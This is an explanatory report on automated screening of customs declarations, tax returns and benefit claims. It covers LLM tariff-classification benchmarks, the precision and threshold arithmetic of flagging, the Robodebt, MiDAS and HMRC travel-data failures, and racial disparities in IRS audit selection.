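The sum covers all inspected consignments. For each one, y is 1 if the officer found a fault and 0 otherwise, and p is its chance of being inspected. A fault found in a consignment with a 2% chance of inspection counts as 50, because about 49 similar ones went uninspected.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 consignments look risky. Officers inspect 60% of them and find 90 faults, which suggests about 150 in the whole group. They also inspect 2% of the other 9,500, or 190 consignments, and find four faults, which suggests about 200 in that group, more than in the risky one. Four faults are too few for a precise estimate, but an authority that inspected only the risky group would have no estimate for the other consignments.

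### Can a language model find the tariff code?

DATE and SISAM look mainly for patterns in past declarations. An LLM could instead read a product description and work out the tariff code from the rules, as a human classifier does. This is difficult even though the rules are public. For example, the plastic thread used in 3D printers is often made of polylactic acid, so a model might choose the code for that material, 3907.70. But the rules for plastics classify thread thicker than 1 mm by its form, so the right code is 3916.90.

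The first six digits of a tariff code are international, and countries add their own after that. Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025), in *ATLAS*, tested models on 200 rulings in which US customs had decided the correct ten-digit code. GPT-5-Thinking got 25% completely right. They also trained an open model, Llama 3.3, on more than 18,000 other rulings. The trained version, Atlas, got 40% right, up from about 2%.

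Importers usually ask for a ruling when the code is unclear, so these products were probably harder to classify than average. But another LLM had written the product descriptions from the rulings, with access to the correct code, so it may have included only the details needed to choose that code.

*HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested systems on messier data from a large online shopping platform, covering 632 products with the sellers' own titles, attributes and photographs. Two specialists classified each product, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The best system, an agent built on GPT-5 that could search the web and see the photographs, got 46.8% of the ten-digit codes right, compared with 95% for experienced human experts.

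The newest of these tests is in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). Some of the researchers work for Chinese customs. They made the model follow six fixed steps instead of planning its own search. It lists the product's features, retrieves about 40 possible four-digit headings, and narrows them to ten. It then reads the legal notes that apply to those ten and keeps three. Finally, it chooses the remaining digits and quotes the notes that support its answer.

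| Test | System | First six digits right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 US rulings | GPT-5-Thinking | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| 200 US rulings | Atlas | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| 632 shop products | GPT-5 with photographs | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| 632 shop products | GPT-5 agent with search and photographs | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| 632 shop products | Six-step workflow with Qwen3.6-plus | 64.2% | Not tested |

Training and web search improved accuracy much more on the last four digits, which are national, than on the first six, which are international. On the rulings, Atlas got only four more products right than GPT-5 at six digits, which could easily be chance. Finding the last four digits is partly a matter of searching the national tariff, while the first six require deciding what the product legally is. Yang and colleagues also gave three agents the decision rules that human experts follow. One agent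 improved slightly, one did no better, and the best one's score fell from 46.8% to 43.8%.

The benchmark's answers may be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the 226 products on which their system disagreed with the benchmark. A different LLM assessed each case from the legal texts, and a customs expert then confirmed or overruled its assessment. They concluded that the system had the better answer in 96 cases and the benchmark in 34. Another 83 were borderline, and in the remaining 13 the product description or the benchmark's answer was faulty.

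If the 96 and the 13 no longer count as errors, the system's accuracy rises from 64.2% to about 81.5%. (The paper gives 85.8%, which doesn't follow from its counts.) The 81.5% is uncertain because the researchers were reviewing their own system and didn't check the 406 cases where it agreed with the benchmark, some of which both could have wrong. Still, the benchmark's makers had found only 2% disagreement when a new expert reclassified a tenth of the products. Trained people can evidently agree on a code and still have trouble justifying it from the rules.

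In screening, borderline cases matter as much as errors. Zhang and colleagues mention HDMI cables, whose classification varies by country. An importer who picks the cheaper of two defensible codes hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

If customs flagged every declaration whose six-digit code differed from the workflow's first choice, it would flag about 36% of correct declarations, going by the benchmark's answers. Flagging only declarations whose code was missing from the model's top three would reduce this to about 22%. Both figures would be lower if many of the benchmark's answers are wrong, but still far too high for millions of declarations. A sensible system would also ignore differences that don't change the duty or a restriction, and look at the importer's record as SISAM does.

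None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which would very likely do better. A more useful test for customs would use ordinary declarations that officers had checked against the goods, including many correct ones.

### Millions of small parcels

Online shopping has made this more urgent. Brazil received 14.9 million international parcels in September 2025, according to the official *Relatório de Resultados do Programa Remessa Conforme (PRC)* (2025). Checking 1% of them for five minutes each would take about 12,400 hours a month, or roughly 80 full-time staff. At the prices in the ATLAS study, having GPT-5-Thinking suggest a code for every parcel would be cheap by comparison, costing about $49,000 a month for one product per parcel.

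Until recently, many countries let small parcels in duty-free, so a wrong code or value often didn't matter much. On August 29, 2025, the United States ended its exemption for shipments worth up to $800. Yuvraj and Devarakonda report that postal services in more than thirty countries suspended deliveries to the US, citing problems with codes and customs paperwork.

PYMNTS's *UPS Automates 90% of Daily Customs Clearances With AI Agents* (2026) reports figures from the private carrier UPS, which in March 2025 handled 13,000 packages a day that needed clearance for duty and cleared 21% of them without manual work. By September, it handled 112,000 a day and cleared 90% without manual work.

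The number needing manual work therefore rose only slightly, from about 10,300 a day to 11,200. UPS avoided a huge increase in clerical work, but the 90% measures automation, not accuracy, since a package with the wrong code can go through as smoothly as one with the right code. UPS prepares these declarations on the importer's behalf, and US customs applies its own risk checks. If both used similar models, they might make the same mistakes, and the government's check would then miss the errors it most needed to catch.

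The European Union changed its customs rules for parcels in two stages in 2026, according to Post & Parcel's *ParcelHero* (2026). On July 1 it introduced a flat duty of €3 on most consumer parcels worth €150 or less, which were previously duty-free. On November 1 it added a €2 handling fee, which also applies to parcels worth more than €150, and started requiring product identifiers for every item. Customs can hold or reject a parcel if the data are incomplete.

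Both charges apply once per tariff code in the parcel. The charges on a parcel with three kinds of product therefore total €15 before value added tax, or €5 if the seller declares everything under one code. The declared value no longer affects the duty on a cheap parcel, which simplifies the calculation, but sellers have a new reason to use the wrong code. A seller could save €10 by describing a toy, a scarf and a phone case as three toys. Sellers also still have a reason to understate the value of goods near the limit. At a 12% duty rate, the duty on a €200 coat would be €24, so a seller could save €21 by declaring it at €150.

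Product identifiers should help with both problems. If officers open one parcel and find that the seller has declared a phone case as a toy, they can search thousands of other declarations for the same identifier. A language model could also compare the description with the seller's website, and it would find the right page much more easily with the identifier.

The EU also plans a Customs Data Hub, which would replace many separate national systems with one place for import data. The European Commission proposed it in 2023, along with a new EU customs authority that would analyse risks across all member states. Under that proposal, online sales would go through the hub from 2028, other importers could start using it in 2032, and everyone would have to use it by 2038. The hub would make it harder for an importer caught declaring a false origin at one port to try again at another, but it would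 also spread a bad risk rule to every country at once.

### Comparing a declaration with an X-ray

X-ray images give customs a record that doesn't come from the importer. *Smarter Screening*, a World Trade Organization case study, reports that Lithuania's customs service has about 1,000 images of trucks and railway wagons to check on a day when all border posts are open. A train can have around 60 wagons, and analysts have up to 30 minutes to check them all, or 30 seconds each.

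They used to spend much of that time matching wagons with paperwork. An error in the wagon number could send officers to the wrong wagon while the risky one passed. Lithuania now uses DIRVA, an AI system it built with the IT company Novian. After each scan, DIRVA checks whether the image is usable and identifies the type of vehicle. It reads the wagon number, from both sides if possible, and uses the number and the scanning date to find the right declaration. This is the same record linkage problem that arises with tax files, though the number painted on each wagon makes it easier.

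DIRVA then searches the X-ray for anomalies, draws a box around anything suspicious and gives the vehicle a risk score. An analyst decides whether officers should open the vehicle. The system cost about €2.2 million, including tax and maintenance, and took roughly two years to build. It relies mainly on models trained on images, not on an LLM.

After an inspection, staff enter the result in DIRVA, and the developers can use it for further training. If officers open only the wagons with high scores, the system could have the same problem as DATE in country T. Lithuania would need to open a few wagons with low scores to find out what DIRVA misses.

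Brazil has tried a general-purpose model, Google's Gemini, on X-rays of small parcels and luggage. Officers type a question in Portuguese, such as whether the bag contains drugs. By October 2024 they had tested only questions about specific prohibited items, and Jambeiro Filho and colleagues call the results promising. The plan was also to ask whether anything in a package did not match its description. That would be more useful for collecting duty, but it is harder because a cheap watch and an expensive one can look almost the same on an X-ray.

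### What travellers declare

Travellers used to make their declarations on a paper card or by choosing a lane at the airport. Some countries now collect them online before the trip. South Africa made its online Traveller Declaration mandatory on July 1, 2026. According to *Border control now starts at your desk* (Davison, 2026), travellers complete it within 24 hours of departure. They give their passport, contact and travel details, and list any goods or money they must declare, including business equipment, product samples, gifts for clients and cash above 100,000 rand. A false declaration can lead to a penalty or the temporary loss of the goods.

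An LLM could help people fill in such a form. A photographer might describe her equipment in ordinary language and learn which items she has to list, which would prevent some honest mistakes. The LLM could also give officers a short list of declarations that don't make sense, such as one from a trader who is going to a trade fair but lists no samples.

A language model can do little about a traveller who leaves a gold watch off the form, because customs may have no record that contradicts his declaration. A false import declaration at least involves an invoice and a supplier that customs can check. If the traveller claimed a tax refund on the watch in the country where he bought it, customs could compare his declaration with that claim, provided that country shared it.

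Without such records, customs has to judge the traveller by other information. Brazil's system connects to airlines' systems and analyses the traveller's economic status, route and earlier trips. It also searches for people who repeatedly take the same flights as the traveller but aren't declared as companions. This pattern could indicate a smuggling group, or colleagues who visit the same client every month.

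### Passenger name records

Much of this information comes from passenger name records (PNR), the files airlines keep on bookings. A record can include the names of everyone on the booking, the route, contact and payment details, seats and baggage. Airlines collect these details to run their flights, so the records aren't always a reliable account of who travelled. A person may book a flight and never take it, which is one reason Britain's use of travel records to stop child benefit went wrong.

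A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send these records for flights into and out of the EU to national police units. The units check every passenger against databases of wanted people and objects. They can also test the records against preset criteria, such as a combination of route, payment method and baggage that is common among drug couriers. An official must review each hit before the unit passes it on.

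A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of these rules. In June 2022, the EU Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly (case C-817/19). Authorities may use the records only against terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel, so an EU customs officer couldn't use them to look for ordinary travellers with an undeclared handbag. The Court also ruled out keeping every passenger's data for five years. After six months, authorities may keep only the data of people for whom there is objective evidence of a risk.

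Because the directive requires criteria to be set in advance, the Court held that authorities may not use machine-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention and review. It was also concerned that if nobody could explain why an opaque program had produced a hit, the passenger would struggle to challenge the result in court.

A system that updated itself from each day's results, as SISAM can, would clearly be a problem under this rule if nobody reviewed the changes. An LLM's weights don't change while it is in use, so it may not be "self-learning" in the Court's sense. But asking it which passengers look suspicious also seems incompatible with the ruling, because it would in effect be generating new criteria for each person, and its reasons would be difficult to verify. Officials could probably use a model to suggest criteria, as long as they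 tested, recorded and approved them before any passenger's data went through the system.

The ruling concerns passenger records and doesn't directly restrict the models that customs services use for freight. Importers can also find out more easily what was flagged, since an officer will normally question a particular code, value or origin.

The Court had figures on the automated checks' errors from the European Commission's 2020 review of the directive. In 2019, the checks flagged 0.59% of passengers, and after human review the units passed on 0.11% of all passengers to the competent authorities. The Court noted that human reviewers had rejected at least five out of six hits across 2018 and 2019. The hits they passed on were only leads for further investigation, so the share that exposed a real crime was presumably even smaller.

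## How often flags would be wrong, and what the errors cost

Human reviewers rejected most of the hits from the EU's passenger checks, which is normal when wrongdoing is rare. A system that wrongly flags only a small share of innocent people can easily produce more false flags than true ones, because there are so many innocent people.

### How precision depends on the base rate

Three numbers determine precision, the share of flagged filings that have the fault being checked for. The base rate, b, is the share of all filings that have the fault. Sensitivity, s, is the share of faulty filings that the system flags. Specificity, c, is the share of filings without the fault that the system does not flag, so 1 − c is the share of those filings that it flags wrongly.

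precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c))

Suppose the IRS screened 160 million returns for serious fraud, 1% of them contained it, and the system caught 90% of those. The table shows the results if the system also wrongly flagged 5% or 0.1% of the other returns. All these inputs are illustrative, because nobody has published the real ones for an LLM.

| | 5% of other returns flagged | 0.1% of other returns flagged |
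|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent returns flagged | 1.44 million | 1.44 million |
| Fraudulent returns missed | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Other returns flagged | 7.92 million | 158,400 |
| All flags | 9.36 million | 1.60 million |
| Precision | 15% | 90% |

If a system correctly cleared 95% of the returns without fraud, 85% of its flags would still be false. At its fiscal 2025 pace of about half a million examinations a year, the IRS would need almost 19 years to examine all the flagged returns in the first column and more than three years for those in the second. If it examined 500,000 randomly chosen returns from the first column, it would find about 77,000 frauds and put 423,000 other taxpayers through an examination. The same number from the second column would include about 450,000 frauds.

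Even if the first system caught all of the fraud instead of 90%, its precision would rise only from 15% to 17%.

An authority usually can't get from the first column to the second just by being stricter about what it flags. In the test of the DATE model on Nigerian customs records, inspecting 1% of declarations instead of 5% would have cut the share of legitimate declarations wrongly selected from about 3% to less than 0.1%, but officers would have caught fewer than half as many illicit ones. To reduce wrong selections without missing more illicit declarations, the authority needs a better model or evidence that the first check didn't use.

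Checking flags against new evidence can make them much more accurate. Suppose a second check used different records and confirmed 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. False flags would fall from 7.92 million to 396,000, and precision would rise from 15% to 77%.

The base rate also depends on what the authority is looking for, since many more returns contain a mistake than serious fraud. If 10% of returns had the fault, the system in the first column would have a precision of 67%. The same flag could therefore be decent evidence of a mistake but poor evidence of fraud.

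### Setting the threshold

Most models produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the authority acts. Let p be the probability that a return is fraudulent, M the cost of missing a fraud, and F the cost of acting against someone who has done nothing wrong. Leaving the return alone has an expected cost of p × M. Acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Acting is therefore better when

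p > F / (F + M)

F depends on what the authority does to the person. The costs below are invented and based on an assumed public loss of $5,000 for each missed fraud.

| Action | Cost if the person is innocent | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Letter with one question | $100 | 2% |
| Examination by mail | $1,000 | 17% |
| Holding back a payment | $5,000 | 50% |
| Finding of fraud, with a penalty | $45,000 | 90% |

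With these costs, a flag with a 15% chance of being right would justify the letter but nothing harsher. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that means punishment requires a probability of guilt of at least ten-elevenths, or about 91%.

The formula only works if the model's probabilities are calibrated. It also ignores staffing. An agency that can examine only 500,000 returns has to start with the highest scores and stop when it runs out of staff, and the lowest score it reaches may be well above the 17% in the table.

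F, the cost of a false flag, is the hardest number to estimate. The authority bears the loss from missed tax, but most of the cost of a false flag falls on the person flagged, who has to search for old payslips, take time off work or go without a payment. If the authority counts only its own costs, its estimate of F will be close to zero, and so will the threshold.

### Why one mistake repeats

Many false flags would fall on people in similar circumstances, although the calculations so far treat the errors as random. An examiner who wrongly treats loans from relatives as sales will harm some of the few hundred people whose cases she handles in a year, and a colleague may get a similar case right. A screening model that made the same mistake would flag Daniel Reyes, whose sister lent him money, and everyone else in the country with a loan from a relative. If most of these people share a nationality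 or have low incomes, the mistake can also be discriminatory, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

The improvement from 15% to 77% assumed that the second check would make different mistakes, so running the same model twice wouldn't achieve it.

Governments have already made this kind of mistake on a large scale, using systems much simpler than an LLM. In three of the best-documented cases, all involving benefits, officials compared records from different sources and treated a mismatch as evidence against the person. A tax authority would use the same method.

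### Robodebt: a year's income spread over 26 fortnights

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for social security overpayments by comparing the income recipients had reported with their tax records. Their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax records typically gave a total for the year. If a person didn't supply fortnightly figures, the scheme could divide the annual total by 26.

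Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Was she on benefits? | No | Yes |
| "Unreported" income while on benefits | – | A$13,000 |

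The annual total and everything she reported are correct, so the A$13,000 comes entirely from the division. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100 (a simplified rule), the scheme would calculate an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, and she would receive a demand for A$5,850.

Deanna Amato, who brought a test case in 2019, was in almost exactly this position. She had worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study on a student benefit. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed the government's data for the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, and describes the results on Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income through the year, compared with about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and 5% to 10% of those on parenting payments.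 Averaging therefore gave the wrong fortnightly income for nearly everyone who had worked.

Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw that quotes the inquiry's report. The scheme replaced much of that work with a calculation it could repeat almost without limit. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. The government used private debt collectors to pursue some of them.

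The government withdrew those debts and promised to refund about A$751 million it had collected, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. In June 2026 a judge approved a second settlement, under which about 125,000 people will share A$475 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people the scheme pursued had gone without food or died by suicide.

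SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is almost exactly the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements, so most of it was probably money the government never had a right to. The refunds and settlements alone come to about A$1.4 billion.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the rules behind automated decisions available so that independent experts can check them. An expert could have quickly found the flaw in the rule Robodebt used.

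### MiDAS: treating silence as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency claimed debts and also accused people of fraud. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) made many of the fraud findings by itself until August 2015. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked and called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

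MiDAS first compared employers' records with benefit claims. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to reply, and those who received paper had 14. The program had no way to distinguish lies from mistakes. If claimants didn't reply in time, it classified them as having knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant also indicated that the mistake was unintentional.

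A consulting firm had advised the agency to offer claimants fewer answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as one that let them blame a mistake. The firm had also recommended that an examiner review each result, but the agency did not always require this. Even under the firm's plan, examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the system, which would have given busy examiners a good reason to agree.

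MiDAS also made an error similar to Robodebt's. *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, a 2018 ruling in the same case, describes a formula that spread a person's income for a quarter evenly over its weeks. Someone who worked for one month and was unemployed for the next two would appear to have worked for the whole quarter.

After a finding of fraud, the agency demanded the overpaid benefits and a penalty two to four times as large. It demanded $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty from Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered a questionnaire that it posted to her online account almost a year after her benefits ended. The agency sent its letters to Kristen Mendyk to an address where she no longer lived. It took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages, and she said she didn't learn of the findings until she tried to claim again in 2017. Her file shows that the system had moved her cases from "pending" to "closed"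 in a few seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

A first state review covered 22,427 of the automatic findings and reversed 93% of them, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The later, full review covered the cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which the person had not appealed. The Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives its results.

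| How the agency made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings of fraud reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, the agency still thought the person had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The discrepancies may therefore have been fairly good evidence of overpayment, but they were very poor evidence of intent, which the penalties depended on.

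The agency also later reversed 44% of the findings in cases that investigators had looked at, so having officials review an LLM's flags may still leave many errors. According to the court, staff could use the same decision rules as the computer, which would lead them to the same mistakes. We can't tell from the table how much the investigators helped, because the agency may have sent them a different kind of case.

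Michigan agreed to suspend collections under the automated system, and a later law prohibits fraud findings based only on a discrepancy found by a computer. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A court did not approve a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people until January 2024, more than eight years after the agency had turned off the automatic findings (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

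### Britain: flights out with no flight back

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, also pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad generally lose it, but many don't tell HMRC they have left. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find them.

In a 2024 pilot, HMRC randomly sampled 200,000 claimants. The Home Office, the interior ministry, checked them against airline data and picked out those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC investigated 4,183 of these matches. It eventually found 2,245 people ineligible and treated the other 1,938 as eligible.

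The pilot is a real example of the precision formula. The travel data wrongly flagged about 1% of the eligible families, but only about 1% of the sample turned out to be ineligible for this reason, so the precision was 54%. A check of payroll records then cleared 527 people who were evidently still working in Britain, which raised the precision to 61%. While it investigated, HMRC stopped payments to everyone else who had been flagged, including 1,411 people who proved to be eligible.

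When HMRC expanded the program in August 2025, it moved the payroll check from the start to the end, after payments had already stopped. The check takes some judgement, but the experienced staff who were supposed to do it weren't available, so HMRC used temporary staff. The search period also grew from one year to five without anyone planning it, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

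The airline data included people who had never boarded, such as a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The data also left out ferries and trains, so a family that flew to France and came home through the Channel Tunnel seemed never to have returned. People in Northern Ireland often fly out from home, return through Dublin and drive across the border. Of the 826 claimants in Northern Ireland who received an enquiry, 744 (90%) were eligible.

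HMRC stopped payments on 23,794 claims. According to the most recent count, in a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases by July 27, 2026. It confirmed that roughly 14,400 of the claimants, or 61%, were eligible and found 9,300 ineligible. About 100 cases were still open.

Those counts could be too high or too low. HMRC stopped paying people who didn't reply, and some of them may have been eligible. It also began letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have cleared some who were ineligible.

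Parents who had travelled to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC asked for bank statements, travel tickets, and letters from schools and doctors. It handled over 22,500 calls about the program. Problems became clear around the middle of October, but HMRC opened about 9,800 enquiries, roughly two-fifths of the total, in the two weeks that began on October 13. A rapid rollout can harm thousands of people between the first complaints and the decision to stop it.

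HMRC apologised, and reinstated and backdated the payments of eligible families. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. It estimates that the rollout saved £60 million. Before the expansion, it had forecast a return of £14 for every £1 spent. That ratio compares the fraud and error prevented with HMRC's own spending, so it doesn't count the weeks families went without child benefit.

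HMRC says staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment. If so, human decisions did little to protect families, because the staff worked from the same incomplete records without a payroll check.

The program restarted in March 2026. HMRC again checks payroll records first, uses data on ferries and trains, and gives parents at least a month to reply before it stops payments. Of the first 650 or so cases to close, almost half were ineligible, up from 39%. The final figure could be higher still, because in the first rollout HMRC closed the easy, eligible cases first, and the share found ineligible rose from 8% in December to 41% in February.

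### What a language model would have changed

None of these systems included an LLM, but one could probably have prevented some of the errors. The British payroll check is the best example. Someone had to look at gaps in pay, pensions and foreign employers, and decide whether the person was working in Britain. An LLM could have attempted this for every claimant before any payment stopped. It could also have spotted families whose child was born after the supposed move abroad, although a one-line rule comparing the two dates would have done the same. In Michigan, where MiDAS offered multiple-choice answers, an LLM could have read an explanation in the claimant's own words. It could also have noticed that the post office kept returning the letters.

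An LLM could not have read records that nobody had collected. If the file contains an outbound flight and no ferry ticket, the model may write that the family left in August and has not returned, unless somebody has told it what the airline data leave out. Asking the model whether anything is missing may not help much, because the models that Sadowski and Chudziak tested usually reported missing facts even when a case was complete. Newer models may be more selective, but if the warning appeared on most files, officials would soon learn to ignore it.

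The averaging in Robodebt is a different kind of fault, because people built it into the procedure. If asked, a capable LLM would very likely reject the claim that annual income shows what someone earned in a particular fortnight. But an agency that had already decided to use averages would probably give the model the averaged figures and tell it to write the letters. A letter might then read, "Our records show that you earned A$1,000 in the fortnight ending 14 September," although the agency would have no such record.

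An LLM could make the Michigan fault harder to see. In its MiDAS notices, the agency accused people of misleading it without explaining why it thought they had done so on purpose. An LLM would readily write an explanation, perhaps that the claimant had reported her wages every week and ignored two letters, so she must have known. Officials and judges would find that more convincing than an unexplained accusation, even though the agency would have no more evidence of intent.

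Fluent letters could also hide how often a mistake repeats. Amato could see at once that the agency had averaged her income over the whole year, and other people could recognise the same averaging in their own debts. If an LLM wrote a different explanation for each of 433,000 people, they and their lawyers would find it much harder to realise that the error was the same.

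## Who is flagged more often

A mistake repeated across a whole country can fall mainly on one group, even if the system has no record of who belongs to it. The best evidence is about the IRS, which doesn't collect data on taxpayers' race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

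The team included researchers from the IRS and the Treasury. They used about 148 million returns for tax year 2014, the roughly 780,000 audits that followed, and nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. In simplified form:

odds of being Black = (Black share ÷ non-Black share) × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

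Each ratio compares how common a name or neighbourhood is among Black people with how common it is among others. Suppose 12% of the population is Black, and a taxpayer's first name is four times as common among Black people, her surname twice as common and her neighbourhood three times as common. The odds that she is Black are 0.12/0.88 × 4 × 2 × 3, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of 77%.

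Multiplying the ratios assumes that names and neighbourhoods are independent within each group, which is doubtful. The researchers got similar results using neighbourhood alone.

"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" compares audit rates for Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. The first counts a taxpayer with a 77% probability of being Black as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. This blurs the two groups, so it tends to understate the gap. It gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers, a ratio of 2.9. The second fits a straight line relating the audit rate to the probability of being Black, then compares the line's values at probabilities of 0 and 1. It tends to overstate the gap if, for example, people with distinctively Black names are also poorer and the IRS audits poorer people more. It gave a ratio of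 4.7.

The researchers checked this reasoning by matching 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters state their race. Both estimates erred in the expected direction, so the true ratio probably lies between them.

### Why the gap arose

Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers with low or moderate incomes. It is refundable, so the government pays out any amount above the tax they owe. The IRS audited an estimated 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants, based on the cautious first method.

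Black taxpayers are also more likely to claim the credit, but this explained only about a fifth of the overall gap in the researchers' preferred breakdown. Different audit rates among claimants explained at least 70%, though that share ranged from 32% to 83% in other reasonable breakdowns. The gap was widest among unmarried men claiming children, at more than four percentage points.

Deliberate discrimination by officials is an unlikely cause, because a computer selected most of these returns without using race. The researchers also found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts, so the difference in audit rates isn't simply due to Black claimants owing more.

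The researchers then used the random audits, which had identified the errors in each return, to simulate other ways of choosing the same number of claimants to audit.

| How the returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
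| Largest predicted unpaid tax of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual unpaid tax of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reverses when the aim changes from recovering credits to finding unpaid tax. To see why, suppose the IRS can examine two of these four invented returns, all of which claim the EITC.

| Return | Chance of an error | Expected credit overclaimed | Expected unpaid tax, including the credit |
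|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt claiming a niece who may live elsewhere | 80% | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Father whose name is missing from his child's birth record | 60% | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Builder who may have hidden most of his sales | 40% | $1,200 | $10,000 |
| Shop owner with suspiciously high costs | 30% | $600 | $6,000 |

If the IRS were looking for the returns most likely to contain errors, or for the largest credit overclaims, it would pick the aunt and the father. To find the most unpaid tax, it would instead pick the builder and the shop owner, because the credit has a maximum and there is no limit to how much income someone can hide.

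In the random audits, about 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent, compared with 16% of others. The rules probably explain some of this gap. A married stepparent can claim a partner's child, but an unmarried partner who helps support the same child generally can't, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. Black claimants were also much less likely to be among the claimants who hid the most business income.

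Racial differences in who was selected depended more on the kind of error than on whether the model ranked returns by the probability or the amount of error. When the researchers trained models to predict whether a return had an error above $100 instead of the size of the error, the models selected Black claimants more often for unpaid tax and less often for overclaimed credits.

Poor data widened the gap. If the IRS had identified the largest credit overclaims perfectly, the gap would have been about half as big. One reason may be that the IRS checks a parent's claim against birth records, and the father's Social Security number was missing for 54% of Black claimants' returns with children, compared with 37% of other claimants' returns with children. The IRS's indicator of an ineligible child wrongly flagged about 5% of Black claimants with valid claims and 3% of other claimants with valid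 claims.

Auditing credit claims is also cheap. An audit of an EITC return cost the IRS about $370 in staff time if the return had substantial business income and about $23 if it did not. Pursuing unpaid tax instead would raise examination costs nearly tenfold for the same number of audits, though the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost.

### What the IRS changed

Daniel Werfel, then IRS commissioner, acknowledged the findings in a letter to the Senate in May 2023. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) reported that its own work had confirmed the general results. It promised far fewer mail audits of refundable credits and said it had changed how its risk score used information about where children live.

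According to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the division responsible for most EITC audits started 86,521 of them in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607. Cutting audits reduces the number of people affected by unequal selection but doesn't by itself make selection fairer. If the IRS had cut everyone's 2014 audit rate by 53%, the rate would have been 1.41% for Black claimants and 0.49% for others, still a ratio of 2.9.

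Changes to the selection method could reduce the ratio. The IRS introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned two machine-learning pilots, one for credit eligibility and one for the business expenses of people claiming credits. It also obtained many of the missing parental Social Security numbers, particularly mothers'. Fathers' numbers were still often missing, and more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers.

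In May 2025 the IRS had no results yet and had not set a measurable goal for reducing the gap. It agreed to monitor the demographics of the taxpayers it selects every year. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) found that the agency's regular reviews of its automated selection system did not consider unintended bias in the data and assumptions.

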